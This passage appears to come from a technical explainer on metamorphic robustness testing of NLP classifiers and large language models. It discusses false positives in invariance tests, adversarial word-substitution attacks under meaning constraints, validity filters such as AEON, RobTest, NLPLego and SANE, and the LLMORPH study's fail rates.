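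The one violation is also weak evidence of bias. The tweet says the joke is on liberals again, with the hashtags "#FortTrump" and "#Poland". "Fort Trump" was a nickname for a proposed American military base in Poland, so the reference no longer makes sense when the program replaces "Poland" with "Samoa". The swap changed the model's prediction from "offensive" to "non-offensive", each with a probability of 0.51.

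### When the alteration corrects the model

Adding typing errors to "holden caulfield did it better" changed DistilBERT's prediction from wrong to right. The model is inconsistent on such a pair, so the pair is not a false positive in the same sense as the others, but the alteration did no harm.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the new prediction is compared with. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) identifies three definitions of failure in research on attacks. Under "prediction change", the model fails if its new prediction differs from its old one. Under "corrupted instance", it fails if the new prediction differs from the correct label of the original text. Under "error region", it fails if the new prediction is wrong for the altered text. The table applies these definitions to four cases, assuming that a model labels both versions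 of the "patchwork" review correctly.

| Case | Predictions | Correct labels | *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*) | *f*(*x*′) ≠ *c*(*x*) | *f*(*x*′) ≠ *c*(*x*′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "beyond horrible", misspelt | Negative, neutral | Negative, negative | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| "holden caulfield", misspelt | Positive, negative | Negative, negative | Failure | Pass | Pass |
| "frustrating" becomes "sparkling" | Negative, positive | Negative, positive | Failure | Failure | Pass |
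| "beyond horrible", neutral both times | Neutral, neutral | Negative, negative | Pass | Failure | Failure |

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition because only it guarantees that the model is wrong about the altered text. A changed prediction guarantees an error there only if the original prediction was right and the alteration left the correct label unchanged.

The drawback is that someone has to label the altered text. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that comparing the new prediction with the original's label avoids this work. A robustness scan uses no labels, so it cannot distinguish the cases in the first three rows of the table.

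### Is a change on an ambiguous text a fault?

The definitions assume that each text has one correct label, but people disagree about how to label many texts. One example is the headline "Saudi Arabia's oil-induced cash crunch may come quicker than you think", whose prediction changed from negative to neutral when the text was capitalized. It could be labeled negative because a cash crunch is bad news, or neutral because the writer is reporting a forecast and expresses no obvious attitude.

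One view is that any such change is a fault. Giskard's reports include the sentence "We expected the predictions not to be affected by this transformation", with no exception for ambiguous texts. The best argument for this view is that consistency matters even when both labels are defensible. If a website removes one user's borderline remark but keeps another user's remark that differs only by a typing error, the first user has a reasonable complaint, even if moderators might have disagreed about both remarks.

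The other view is that only harmful changes matter. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, argue that invariance to word swaps is too narrow an idea of robustness, and that nothing guarantees that the swaps respect the task. They propose comparing performance instead. If *p* is the model's performance on the task, *p*′ its average performance on the altered texts and τ a small tolerance, the model is robust when

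*p*′ ≥ *p* − τ

The altered texts may therefore get different predictions, and performance on them may even improve. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska also require that an ideal judge would accept each altered text as a valid example of the task, which excludes nonsense. Under this definition, a prediction that changes from one defensible label to another doesn't lower the model's score, provided the scoring accepts both. But someone has to supply the labels, so the definition can't simply replace the fail rate in a scan.

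The choice should depend on how the predictions are used. A company that tracks the average sentiment of 100,000 tweets can tolerate changed predictions on ambiguous tweets, especially if the changes go in both directions. A system that selects individual messages for deletion should meet the stricter standard.

Even then, retraining may be the wrong remedy. A classifier that must choose one label has a boundary between its classes, and small alterations will always push some texts across it. Sending uncertain cases to a person, or adding an "unclear" class, would address the problem more directly. Diochnos and colleagues mention research on images so confusing that people might reasonably answer "I do not know", and a classifier could have the same option. A jump from near certainty in one label to near certainty in another is different, because the model's scores give no sign that the text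 is ambiguous.

### How to judge a violation by hand

A developer can sort violations with the following procedure. It works best if the person judging the texts doesn't see the predictions until step 3, since a confident prediction can influence the judgement.

1. Read the follow-up text alone. If you can't understand it, the pair is invalid. Reading the source text first makes this step useless, because anyone who has just read "capital" will recognise it in "apitpul".
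2. Write down the label you would give the follow-up text, then do the same for the source text. "Could be either" is a permissible answer. If the alteration gave you a reason to change your label, invariance is the wrong expectation for this pair.
3. Look at the outputs and check that they really differ. Two wordings of the same answer are a comparison error.
4. If the model is random, run it at least ten times on each text. If the answers vary about as much on the source text alone, the alteration is probably not the cause.
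5. Compare the predictions with your labels. A change from right to wrong is a harmful fault. A change from wrong to right is instability without harm. If both labels are defensible, record the pair as ambiguous.

In the scan of the offensive language model, one tweet in capitals sarcastically congratulates a woman on retweeting "THE ONE PERSON DUMBER THAN SHE IS". It is easy to read, and it is offensive because it calls two people stupid. The version in ordinary case makes the same insult, yet the prediction changed from offensive (0.65) to non-offensive (0.59), so this is a harmful fault. Even if the capitals expressed anger, it would still be a harmful fault, because anger would make the insult worse.

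In one tweet from the scan of the sentiment classifier, the writer sighs, promises to keep painting someone's Batman miniatures and mentions a possible break to finish some figures for Malifaux, a tabletop game. The tweet ends with a smiley, ":)", which makes the whole message friendly, so "positive" is the better label. Punctuation removal deleted the colon but left the bracket, so the altered tweet ends "my Malifaux done )". Without the smiley, the sigh and the mention of other work make "neutral" seem a fair label. The model's prediction also changed from positive (0.59) to neutral (0.50). The reported failure is a false positive because the alteration removed the clearest sign of the writer's mood.

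The Saudi headline is just as readable in capitals. Both "negative" and "neutral" are defensible labels, and capitals are common in headlines, so they give no reason to prefer one over the other. The model is inconsistent, but whether that did any harm depends on the labelling rules. The change from "negative" to "neutral" is an error if the task is to identify bad news, but a correction if the task is to identify the writer's attitude. Without a rule that settles this, the developer should record the pair as ambiguous.

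## How common are false positives, and how far can they be filtered out?

In tests that replace words, almost half of the reported failures can be false positives. Huang and colleagues applied four test-generation techniques to five datasets from three language tasks, had people rate the resulting test cases, and found that 44% were false positives.

A transformation can change a review's meaning without changing its correct label, as when "the acting was fine" becomes "the lighting was fine". If a model labelled the original text correctly and then changes its prediction, it has made a real error. A tester who discards every text whose meaning has changed will therefore discard real errors along with false positives.

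The 44% is a share of the generated test cases. Such techniques normally keep substituting words until the prediction changes, so a finished test case is already a reported failure. The 44% therefore estimates the share of reported failures that are false. The share of all word substitutions that change the correct label may be much lower.

Huang and colleagues published their raw ratings and the script that computes their statistics, so testers can calculate the rates for the technique and dataset closest to their own.

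### How a few bad alterations produce many false positives

A transformation that rarely changes the correct label can still produce many false positives, because a good model changes its prediction on most of the pairs where it should and on few of the others. Let *q* be the share of altered texts whose correct label has changed, *s* the chance that the model's prediction changes with it, and *r* the model's true fail rate on the remaining pairs. Then

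share of violations that are false positives = *qs* / (*qs* + (1 − *q*)*r*)

As a hypothetical example, suppose a synonym swap changes the correct label of 5% of texts, and the model correctly changes its prediction in 90% of those cases. If the model fails on 20% of the valid pairs, 19% of its violations are false positives. That share rises to 49% if it fails on 5% of valid pairs, and to 83% if it fails on 1%. A high share of false positives can therefore be a sign that the model is robust, and the share measured on one model does not reliably predict the share for another.

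Human-written substitutions provide evidence of this effect. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), participants replaced words to mislead a classifier. Human judges found that 90% of the texts that failed to change the prediction kept their original sentiment, compared with only 58% of those that succeeded. When the participants also had to preserve the sentiment and keep the text natural, their success rate fell to 49%.

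### Which transformations damage the text?

Figures for word substitution are a bad guide to other transformations. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, measured this for their toolkit RobTest. For each transformation and each degree of severity, they took 50 altered texts that had changed a model's prediction, and three annotators voted on whether each was valid. A valid text had to keep its original label and the meaning of the part that determines the label. These are the percentages of valid texts:

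| Transformation | 5% altered | 10% | 30% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym from a dictionary | 44 | 32 | 20 | 14 | 14 |
| Word predicted from the context | 46 | 44 | 32 | 20 | 6 |
| Different inflection, such as "watched" for "watch" | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Typing errors, one per altered word | 100 | 100 | 100 | 82 | 64 |
| Typing errors, no limit per word | 96 | 94 | 26 | 6 | 2 |

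Severity is a share of characters in the last row and a share of words in the others. Restructuring whole sentences, which Chen and colleagues measured on a different scale, did worst, with only 28% of the texts valid at its mildest setting.

Two of these cells are close to the default settings of real tools. Giskard appears to alter 5% of characters, and 96% of the texts in the matching cell were valid. TextFlint alters 30% of words with one edit each, and 100% of the texts in that cell were valid. Most of the typing-error failures that these tools report are therefore probably valid. But the 96% comes from only 50 texts, 48 of them valid, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to 99%. The annotators also saw the source text next to the altered one, which makes a misspelling much easier to decipher.

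RobTest's transformations don't include converting text to upper case. This conversion leaves every word in place, so it can't confuse two senses of "charged" or turn a complaint into praise. It causes false positives mainly in tasks where capitals are themselves a clue, such as detecting anger, so their number depends on the task. The 44% therefore shouldn't be applied to a scan in which capitals changed 48% of predictions.

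How much a transformation changes the text matters as much as the kind of change. Chen and colleagues had annotators check three established attacks that alter a text as much as needed. Only 20.0% of the texts from a synonym attack were valid, compared with 25.5% from an attack that predicts words from the context and 31.5% from one that adds typing errors.

### What happens to attacks under stricter limits

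TextFooler attacks a classifier by swapping words for others with similar embeddings until the prediction changes. It changed one reviewer's "riveting" to "baffling" and "romantic ride" to "sappy motorbike". In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked judges whether the changes made by TextFooler and an older attack, GeneticAttack, preserved the meaning. The judges answered from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and the researchers proposed 4 as the minimum acceptable average. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70.

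The wording of that question matters because readers may call two sentences similar when they differ by only one word, even if that word reverses the meaning. Earlier studies had often asked only whether the two texts were similar.

The altered texts also read badly. The grammar checker LanguageTool found more errors in the altered version than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's pairs and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Some were errors people almost never make, such as "we can appreciative it anyway". Judges shown a mix of real and altered film reviews told them apart 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

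Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler. A replacement word had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the original word, up from 0.5, and the altered text as a whole needed a similarity of at least 0.98 to the source text. The grammar checker also had to find no new errors. They ran both versions against BERT classifiers and then removed one limit at a time. The table gives the percentage of texts for which the attack succeeded:

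| Dataset | TextFooler | All limits | Without word limit | Without whole-text limit | Without grammar check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, long film reviews | 85.0 | 13.9 | 87.1 | 45.0 | 15.0 |
| Yelp, business reviews | 93.2 | 5.3 | 74.6 | 22.9 | 5.8 |
| MR, single sentences from reviews | 86.6 | 10.6 | 52.9 | 28.7 | 11.6 |
| SNLI, logical inference | 94.5 | 7.2 | 69.8 | 31.2 | 9.0 |
| MNLI, logical inference | 95.1 | 14.8 | 82.7 | 44.4 | 15.4 |

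The judges' average rating for meaning rose to 4.06 on IMDB, 3.94 on Yelp and 4.18 on MR. Morris and colleagues conclude that models are relatively robust to current synonym attacks when the attacks must preserve meaning and grammar.

That conclusion is fair for these attacks, but the fall of 71 to 88 percentage points doesn't mean that this many of the original successes were invalid. With an average rating of 3.28, many of the pairs must have been acceptable, and a limit of 0.9 also rules out good synonyms whose vectors are further apart. One attack that survived the limits changed "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", and BERT's prediction went from negative to positive. This is a real fault, but the change is very small, and a test made up of such changes would reveal little about how a model handles different vocabulary.

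The limits can also change which of two attacks looks stronger. TextFooler had a higher published success rate than GeneticAttack because its limits were looser. When Morris and colleagues gave both attacks the same limits, GeneticAttack's search method did slightly better, with success rates of 12.0% against 10.6% on MR under the strict limits and 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose ones.

### Why a long text needs a local check

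On IMDB's long reviews, removing the word limit restored the attack completely, although the whole-text limit of 0.98 was still in force. On single sentences it restored the attack only partly. A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose the vector for a text is the average of its word vectors, that different words have unrelated vectors of equal length, and that a bad substitute has a similarity of 0.3 to the word it replaces. After one swap in a text of *n* words, the similarity of the two texts is

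(*n* − 1 + 0.3) / *n*

This gives 0.965 for a 20-word sentence, which is below the limit, but 0.9965 for a 200-word review. The longer text could contain five such swaps and still pass.

AEON avoids this problem by comparing small patches of text. To judge whether the meaning is intact, it works in three steps:

1. It compares the source text with the follow-up text and locates each edit.
2. It cuts out a patch around the edit, consisting of the altered word and its neighbours, from both texts.
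3. It converts the two patches into vectors and measures their similarity. A low score indicates that the meaning has probably changed.

In the question about the iPhone, the patches might be "after 100% charged" and "after 100% indicted". One of the three words differs, so the swap greatly affects the score, however long the question is. The simplified formula would give the patches a similarity of 0.77. The same swap would pass a dictionary lookup.

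AEON's second score measures naturalness, using a masked language model to estimate how probable each word of the follow-up text is, given the rest. After "plugged in after 100%", the model would give "charged" a high probability and "indicted" almost none, so the text with "indicted" gets a poor score. Because the naturalness score doesn't depend on the source text, it can help catch clumsy wording but can't detect a fluent change of meaning, such as "a sparkling patchwork".

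Huang and colleagues compared AEON with existing measures by average precision. To calculate it, a program ranks the test cases from worst score to best, computes the share of bad cases from the top of the ranking down to each truly bad one, and averages these shares. If the bad cases among five are first, second and fourth, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4)/3 ≈ 0.92. AEON beat the best existing measure by 10% at finding cases with a changed meaning, and by more than 15% at finding unnatural ones.

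Average precision is informative only when compared with a baseline. If 70% of the cases were bad, even a random ranking would score about 0.7, so 0.8 would be a modest improvement. Average precision also measures only how well the cases are ranked, so a tester who wants to discard bad cases automatically still has to choose a cut-off score.

### Where a single cut-off goes wrong

A filter designed for word substitution can reject the tests needed to check robustness to typing errors. Chen and colleagues give the example of a review with "chancs" for "chances" and "takke" for "take". Readers can understand it, and real users write like this, but a similarity or fluency limit may well remove it. They criticise two toolkits, TextFlint and OpenAttack, for applying the same similarity threshold to every transformation.

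To compare filters, Chen and colleagues used each one to sort altered texts into five levels of predicted validity, then checked whether human judgements of validity rose from level to level. Sentence similarity, grammar errors and fluency all gave inconsistent trends. The simplest predictor, how much of the text the program had altered, did better.

RobTest therefore keeps every text, but tests a model at several severities and gives milder tests more weight. By default, the mildest test counts for half of the final score, the next for a quarter, and so on. When RobTest added typing errors to film review sentences, one RoBERTa model averaged 90.1% accuracy with 5% of characters altered and 54.4% with 60% altered. The combined score was 82.7. Keeping every text avoids losing genuine faults, but the invalid texts at high severity still lower the score a little.

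Grammar checks add least when a similarity limit is already in place. In experiments by Morris and colleagues, removing the grammar check raised attack success by less than two percentage points on every dataset. The checks are mainly useful for removing ungrammatical tests that a developer would otherwise have to read.

### Relations chosen for the task

NLPLego, the tool from Ji and colleagues, had far fewer false positives without any filter of this kind. Around 95.7% of the failures that judges examined were genuine. The tool first strips a sentence down to its grammatical core, such as "Downtown Jacksonville was ravaged by a fire". It then puts the removed phrases back one at a time, sometimes with a word changed, which gives a family of related sentences. What the model should do with them depends on the task:

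- In reading comprehension, the answer should stay the same when the passage keeps its meaning.
- In sentiment analysis, adding a positive phrase should not make the text more negative, and the reverse. The test allows a change of up to 0.1 in the probability.
- In detecting duplicate questions, a question with an added detail should count as different from the question without it.

For reading comprehension, NLPLego uses synonyms from WordNet, a method that did badly in RobTest's evaluation. NLPLego probably does better largely because it doesn't change any phrase related to the question or the answer, so most of its substitutions can't affect the correct answer. It also matches the number of nouns and the tense of verbs.

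Ji and colleagues compared their tool with the automatic tests in CheckList. Two of eight graduate students in English judged each suspected failure, and the group discussed the cases on which they disagreed. These are the percentages of genuine failures:

| Task | Model | NLPLego | CheckList |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | ALBERT | 98.1 | 90.9 |
| Reading comprehension | XLNet | 95.8 | 88.2 |
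| Sentiment | ERNIE 2.0 | 96.7 | 68.2 |
| Sentiment | RoBERTa | 98.2 | 64.7 |
| Duplicate questions | ERNIE 2.0 | 93.5 | 88.7 |
| Duplicate questions | RoBERTa | 91.8 | 95.8 |

CheckList's low figures for sentiment are mostly due to its added negations, which can leave a neutral sentence neutral.

In all three tasks, some of the remaining errors came from faulty sentences, as when a synonym swap turned the fixed phrase "to date" into "to appointment". In sentiment analysis, some sentences already contained a negation, which reversed the effect of the added phrase. In the duplicate-question task, some additions changed nothing, such as a "the" that the tool had wrongly removed and then restored.

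The figure for duplicate questions also depends on a strict definition of "same meaning". One reported failure pairs "Which country is most suitable for an Indian electronic engineer?" with the same question plus "to work and study". The judges had to decide whether the two mean the same thing, and strictly they don't. But a website that merges duplicates might reasonably merge these, and by that standard the model was right.

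Repairing a relation from examples of its false positives can leave others in place. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case from ordinary software, in a program that reads YAML configuration files. The test assumed that adding spaces to the end of a file never matters, but after certain symbols it does. ChatGPT repaired the test using examples of these false positives, which removed similar cases but not all the others. A developer who excludes "miss" from a list of gendered titles after seeing two tweets that produced false positives should likewise expect others to remain.

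### Language models as judges of validity

A language model can check each pair more flexibly than a similarity score can. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) reports an early test in which GPT-4 and human judges assessed altered texts from three attacks for grammar, meaning and how noticeable the change was. For both GPT-4 and the human judges, more than half of the examples chosen as most natural came from the attack that used a language model to write them. Their agreement on the best attack overall is encouraging, but a filter has to judge individual pairs correctly.

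Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, use a smaller model trained on logical inference. It estimates the probability that the follow-up text *x*′ follows from the source text *x*, and the probability of the reverse. The meaning score is the lower of the two:

meaning score = min(P(*x*′ follows from *x*), P(*x* follows from *x*′))

Entailment needs to be checked in both directions. "The acting was good" follows from "The acting was superb, but the plot was weak", although it leaves out the criticism. Checking whether the longer sentence also follows from the shorter one should catch the omission.

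A second score catches clumsy wording. It is based on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The score is the logarithm of the follow-up text's perplexity minus the logarithm of the source text's perplexity. A score of 0.25 means that the alteration raised perplexity by about 28%. The difference is a fairer measure than the follow-up text's perplexity alone because some source texts are already odd.

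Chen and Besenk report that annotators confirmed the label of a high proportion of the accepted texts, but their illustrative examples are less reassuring. Changing "superb" to "good" gets a meaning score of 0.74. Adding "despite being a disaster to some" to a sentence that calls a film a masterpiece gets 0.78, even though nothing in the source text supports the addition. Changing "a fresh perspective" to "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective" gets 0.65. A cut-off of 0.7 would remove the "terrible" example, but no cut-off could accept the change to "good" and reject the "disaster" addition, because the addition scores higher.

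Testers found 2.3 times as many verified failures with this method as with simpler ways of altering texts. A failure counts as verified if the pair passed the filter, so the count includes any pairs that the filter wrongly passed.

Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, split the question of validity into three. Their tool generates tests for language models that score other texts, for instance for toxicity. It calls each combination of an alteration and an expected result a recipe. Language models then check whether

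- the recipe suits the task (*A*),
- the altered text really contains the intended change (*Z*), and
- the expected result applies to this particular pair (*I*).

A test is valid only if all three hold, so

P(valid) = P(*A*) × P(*Z* given *A*) × P(*I* given *A* and *Z*)

If each step succeeded 90% of the time, to take an invented figure, only 73% of the tests would be valid.

The three questions distinguish cases that a similarity score does not. The expectation that capitalization should never affect an offensive-language detector fails the first question. A synonym swap that turns "frustrating" into "sparkling" fails the second, because the words are not synonyms. Removing the punctuation from the tweet about Batman miniatures passes the first two in most sentiment tasks but fails the third, because it also removes a smiley. Failing the first question is a reason to drop or change the whole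 transformation, whereas failing either of the others affects only individual pairs.

Ludwick and Hsiao compared SANE with the Judge Reliability Harness, which uses a fixed list of recipes. Across five scoring criteria, SANE produced 108 distinct recipes that suited their task, against seven for the harness, and 3.7 times as many validated groups of tests. A fixed list is a handicap here because the expected effect of a change depends on the criterion. For example, adding relevant detail should lower a score for concision but may raise a score for coverage. SANE's tests of faithfulness also ranked 11 models in nearly the same order as human labels did, with a rank correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.10 for the harness. This is good evidence that the tests are useful as a group. However, language models judged the individual pairs, so the validity figures depend on how accurate those judgements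 were.

*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) notes that the similarity score LLMORPH uses to compare answers effectively becomes part of the oracle. A filter effectively becomes part of it too. If the judge misreads the follow-up text in the same way as the model under test, it may reject a valid pair and so leave a real fault out of the report.

### Precision and lost faults

Making any filter stricter removes more false positives but also discards more genuine faults. Suppose a scan produces 1,000 violations from word substitutions and 44% are false positives, as in AEON's study, leaving 560 genuine faults. In this example, with invented figures for the filter, a lenient setting keeps 90% of the genuine faults and half of the false positives, while a strict setting keeps 40% of the genuine faults and 5% of the false positives.

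| | No filter | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine faults kept | 560 | 504 | 224 |
| False positives kept | 440 | 220 | 22 |
| Violations left to read | 1,000 | 724 | 246 |
| Precision (genuine share of those left) | 56% | 70% | 91% |
| Genuine faults lost | 0 | 56 | 336 |

The strict setting suits a developer who wants clear examples to show colleagues, since nine out of ten are genuine. It is also safer for producing training data. Morris and colleagues found that adding 7,382 examples from the original TextFooler to a classifier's training data lowered its accuracy, while adding 825 from the strict version raised it slightly. Neither set made the classifier significantly more robust, so good examples alone are not enough to fix that weakness.

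For estimating a fail rate, the strict setting can be worse than no filter. Suppose the 1,000 violations came from 10,000 pairs. Genuine faults alone make up 5.6% of the pairs, which is above a 5% threshold. If the developer filters the violations but still divides by 10,000, the strict setting gives a fail rate of 2.5%, and the scan misses a real issue. The lenient setting gives 7.2%, which is still above the threshold.

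Filtering all 10,000 pairs before running the model fixes this by removing rejected pairs from the denominator as well. This helps only if the filter is equally likely to accept pairs the model passes and pairs it fails. Strict filters probably favour the mildest alterations, which are also the easiest for a model, so the fail rate will still tend to be too low.

### Reading a sample

Human review is the only remedy that doesn't depend on another model's judgement, and a developer can review just a sample. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that synonym swaps changed 150 of 1,000 predictions. The developer picks 50 of the 150 at random and finds 28 genuine faults, or 56%. The corrected fail rate is 15% × 0.56 = 8.4%. The 95% interval for the share of genuine faults runs from 42% to 69%, so the corrected rate probably lies between 6.3% and 10.3%. That whole range is above 5%, so the result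 still counts as an issue, and the developer needs to read the other 100 pairs only if they want to use them.

The sample has to be random within each transformation. Cho and colleagues, who found 62% of 967 violations to be genuine, sampled equally from every combination of model, task and relation so that relations with many violations would not dominate. Equal sampling is a good way to find out which relations are unreliable, but it gives a relation with 10,000 violations the same weight as one with 100. To estimate the overall share of genuine violations, a tester has to weight the results by the number of violations each combination produced.

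Human judges also disreed at times about NLPLego's failures. Their Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.78 for duplicate questions, 0.71 for reading comprehension and 0.66 for sentiment. A second reader is therefore most useful for sentiment tests.

A developer who uses a filter should read a sample of the violations it rejects. In the example with 1,000 violations, the strict filter discards 754, including 336 genuine faults. A random sample of 50 rejected violations would contain about 22 genuine faults, enough to show that the setting is too strict. The lenient filter discards 276, and a random sample of 50 of those would contain about ten genuine ones.

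## How well does the method work on large language models?

A large language model can perform many tasks, so the tester has to write an instruction in the prompt, the text the model receives, to specify which one it should do. The tester also has to decide when two freely worded answers count as the same. Both decisions affect the fail rate.

*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The prompt contained a passage, a question, and an instruction to use only the passage and to write "unknown" if the passage didn't give the answer. The passage said that a glacier forms in an area called a cirque, and the question asked which geological features glaciers form. GPT-4o answered "unknown". After the program added random spaces to the text, GPT-4o answered "cirque".

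Glaciers carve cirques, so the second answer is true, but that fact isn't in the passage. Without the instruction to use only the passage, "cirque" would have been the better answer. The pair is a violation with or without that instruction, but which answer is wrong depends on it. LLMORPH keeps the instruction the same in both runs and changes only the passage or the question.

### When do two answers count as the same?

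If the prompt restricts the model to a few labels, the program can compare the answers letter by letter. For free text, LLMORPH uses a small language model to convert each answer into a vector and computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors. Cho and colleagues started with a cut-off of 0.6, read a set of trial outputs, and then chose the cut-offs that kept 75% of the genuine violations. The resulting cut-offs were 0.8 for relations that require the same answer and 0.4 for relations that require a different one.

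Two answers with a similarity of 0.6 therefore fail both kinds of test, because they are neither close enough to count as the same nor far enough apart to count as different. The choice of 75% also meant the comparison missed a quarter of the genuine violations in the trial outputs.

For sentiment, LLMORPH prompts the model for a numeric score and allows a difference of 0.1. This is stricter than comparing classes, since a review whose score moves from 0.70 to 0.85 fails the test even though it is still clearly positive.

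Similarity scores work worst when a question has several correct answers, such as "son" and "successor" in the test about Charles I and Charles II.

### How the LLMORPH study worked

Cho and colleagues searched Google Scholar for work on metamorphic testing and language, and found 1,024 papers from 1998 to June 2024. The 44 that stated explicit relations yielded the catalogue of 191, which covers 24 tasks. They implemented 36 of these relations, favouring those that suit several tasks, and applied them to four tasks:

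- answering questions about a passage
- deciding whether one sentence follows from another
- rating the sentiment of film reviews
- naming the relation between two people or things in a text

The study used 1,000 texts for each task, drawn from a well-known labelled dataset. It tested GPT-4 (version gpt-4-1106), Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and Hermes 2, a smaller open model. When an input had two parts, such as a passage and a question, the program altered one, then the other, then both.

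Ordinary code performed 15 of the 36 text transformations, such as adding spaces, and Hermes 2 performed the rest, including paraphrases. Cho and colleagues did not formally validate Hermes 2's rewrites, and they acknowledge that using one of the tested models to write the tests may have introduced bias.

They report 561,267 tests in total, although their results tables add up to 549,548. The difference is too small to affect the conclusions.

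### How often did the models fail?

The average fail rate was 18%, but it varied enormously between relations:

| Alteration | Required output | Fail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Take three sentences where A implies B and B implies C | A does not contradict C | 0% |
| Change the capitalisation | Same | 10% |
| Add spaces | Same | 12% |
| Imitate scanning errors | Same | 15% |
| Paraphrase | Same | 17% |
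| Replace words with synonyms | Same | 19% |
| Imitate keyboard mistakes | Same | 21% |
| Remove keywords | Different | 39% |
| Swap two things in a one-way relation, such as parent and child | Opposite relation | 80% |

Cho and colleagues report that the relation in the last row has many failures and few false positives, so it probably exposes a real weakness.

The fail rate varied more by task than by model. It was 12% for question answering, 17% for logical inference, 25% for sentiment and 32% for naming relations. Across models, it was 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama and 21% for Hermes 2.

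The sentiment texts came from SST-2, the collection on which typing errors changed 13% of DistilBERT's predictions. LLMORPH compared numerical scores instead of two classes, and some of its relations required the score to change, so the 25% does not show that the large models are less robust than DistilBERT.

### Comparison with labels

Because the datasets had labels, Cho and colleagues could also check whether each answer to a source text was right. These are the approximate shares of all tests:

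| | Source answer right | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Metamorphic test passed | 53% | 27% |
| Metamorphic test failed | 11% | 10% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The bottom row adds up to 21%, not 18%. Several individual relations in the results tables have the same kind of mismatch, and the paper doesn't explain it.

According to the table, the model's answer to the original text was wrong in 37% of the tests. The metamorphic test failed in 27% (10/37) of those, and in 17% (11/64) of the tests where the answer was right. A failure is therefore only weak evidence that the model's original answer was wrong.

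In 27% of tests, the model passed despite answering the source text incorrectly, usually with a similar mistake on both texts. The task of naming relations inflates this figure. Its share was 57%, partly because the researchers picked one of several listed relations at random as the correct answer. The share for the other three tasks together was about 21%.

Cho and colleagues conclude from the 11% that metamorphic tests find faults that labelled tests miss. This is true only because they used the labels to check the source answers alone. If an alteration leaves the correct answer unchanged, the label also applies to the follow-up text, so a model that answered the source text correctly and the follow-up text differently would fail a labelled test too. A developer who has labels can therefore find most of these faults by altering the labelled texts.

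### How many of the violations were genuine?

The researchers checked a sample of violations by hand and judged 62% to be genuine. The paper gives the sample size as 937 in its introduction but 967 in the section on the check. The larger number fits the method better, because the researchers took three violations from each combination of model, task and relation. With 3 models and 108 pairs of task and relation, that makes 972, and the sample would be slightly smaller because relations that rarely failed had fewer than three violations to take.

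Faulty transformations were the most common cause of false positives. In question answering, 31% of the false positives arose because the similarity score did not match "unknown" with other wordings of the same answer. In relation extraction, 24% arose because both answers were correct. Logical inference had no comparison errors because the model could choose from only three labels. Across metamorphic relations and tasks, the share of false positives ranged from 0% to 70%.

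The share of all tests that revealed a genuine fault cannot be calculated by multiplying 62% by 18%, which gives 11%, because the researchers sampled every combination equally, however many violations it produced. Keyboard mistakes caused about 5,100 violations, of which the researchers read at most 36, or one in 140. Joining two conclusions that both follow from the same text caused about 30, of which they read up to nine, or nearly one in three. If keyboard mistakes produce a larger share of false positives than the rarer relation, the overall share of genuine violations is below 62%.

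The repeated runs provide evidence that the sample differs from the violations as a whole. About 22% of the sampled violations occurred in all ten runs (21% of the genuine ones and 23% of the false positives), compared with 28% of all violations.

Cho and colleagues also collected false-positive rates from 15 earlier studies of metamorphic testing on language software. Most studies reported a range:

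| Task | Studies | Lowest and highest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 8 | 0–57% |
| Question answering | 4 | 0–38% |
| Finding names in text | 1 | 2–20% |
| Working out what pronouns refer to | 1 | 0% |
| Various | 1 | 2–8% |

The LLMORPH paper describes its 38% as comparable to the results of 15 earlier studies. This is generous, since only four of them reached 38% even in their worst experiment, though AEON's 44% for word substitutions is higher. The earlier studies mostly tested a few relations on a single task, so their designers could fit the relations to that task. LLMORPH applied the same relations to several tasks, including some they weren't designed for.

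### What ten runs reveal

Repeating the 99,099 violations was particularly good at exposing false positives in which both answers meant "unknown". Of these, 88% occurred in at most five of the ten runs and none occurred in all ten, because the error disappeared when the model worded its answer differently.

The study did not repeat the tests that passed the first time, and many of them would probably have failed in a later run. A pair that fails in one run out of ten has only a 10% chance of failing in the first, so each such pair in the data stands for about ten in the whole set of tests. More generally, if *n*ₖ is the number of first-run violations that failed *k* times out of ten, then

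estimated number of pairs that fail at least once in ten runs = Σₖ *n*ₖ × 10/*k*

Based on the published shares, this comes to about 247,000 pairs, or 45% of all tests. Only about 28,000 pairs, or 5%, failed every time, while a single run gives a fail rate of 18%. A language model's fail rate therefore depends heavily on whether the tester counts pairs that fail once, usually or always.

### METAL and MMT4NL

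LLMORPH took some of its relations from an earlier tool, *METAL* (Hyun, Guo and Babar, 2023), which used templates to generate hundreds of relations and tested three language models. METAL's measure combines the attack success rate (the share of alterations that change the output) with the similarity of the texts. This improves on counting changes alone, because an alteration that rewrites the whole text should not get full credit for changing the answer. But according to Cho and colleagues, METAL's developers did not check by hand how many of their reported failures were false positives. METAL also implemented 13 basic relations, compared with LLMORPH's 36.

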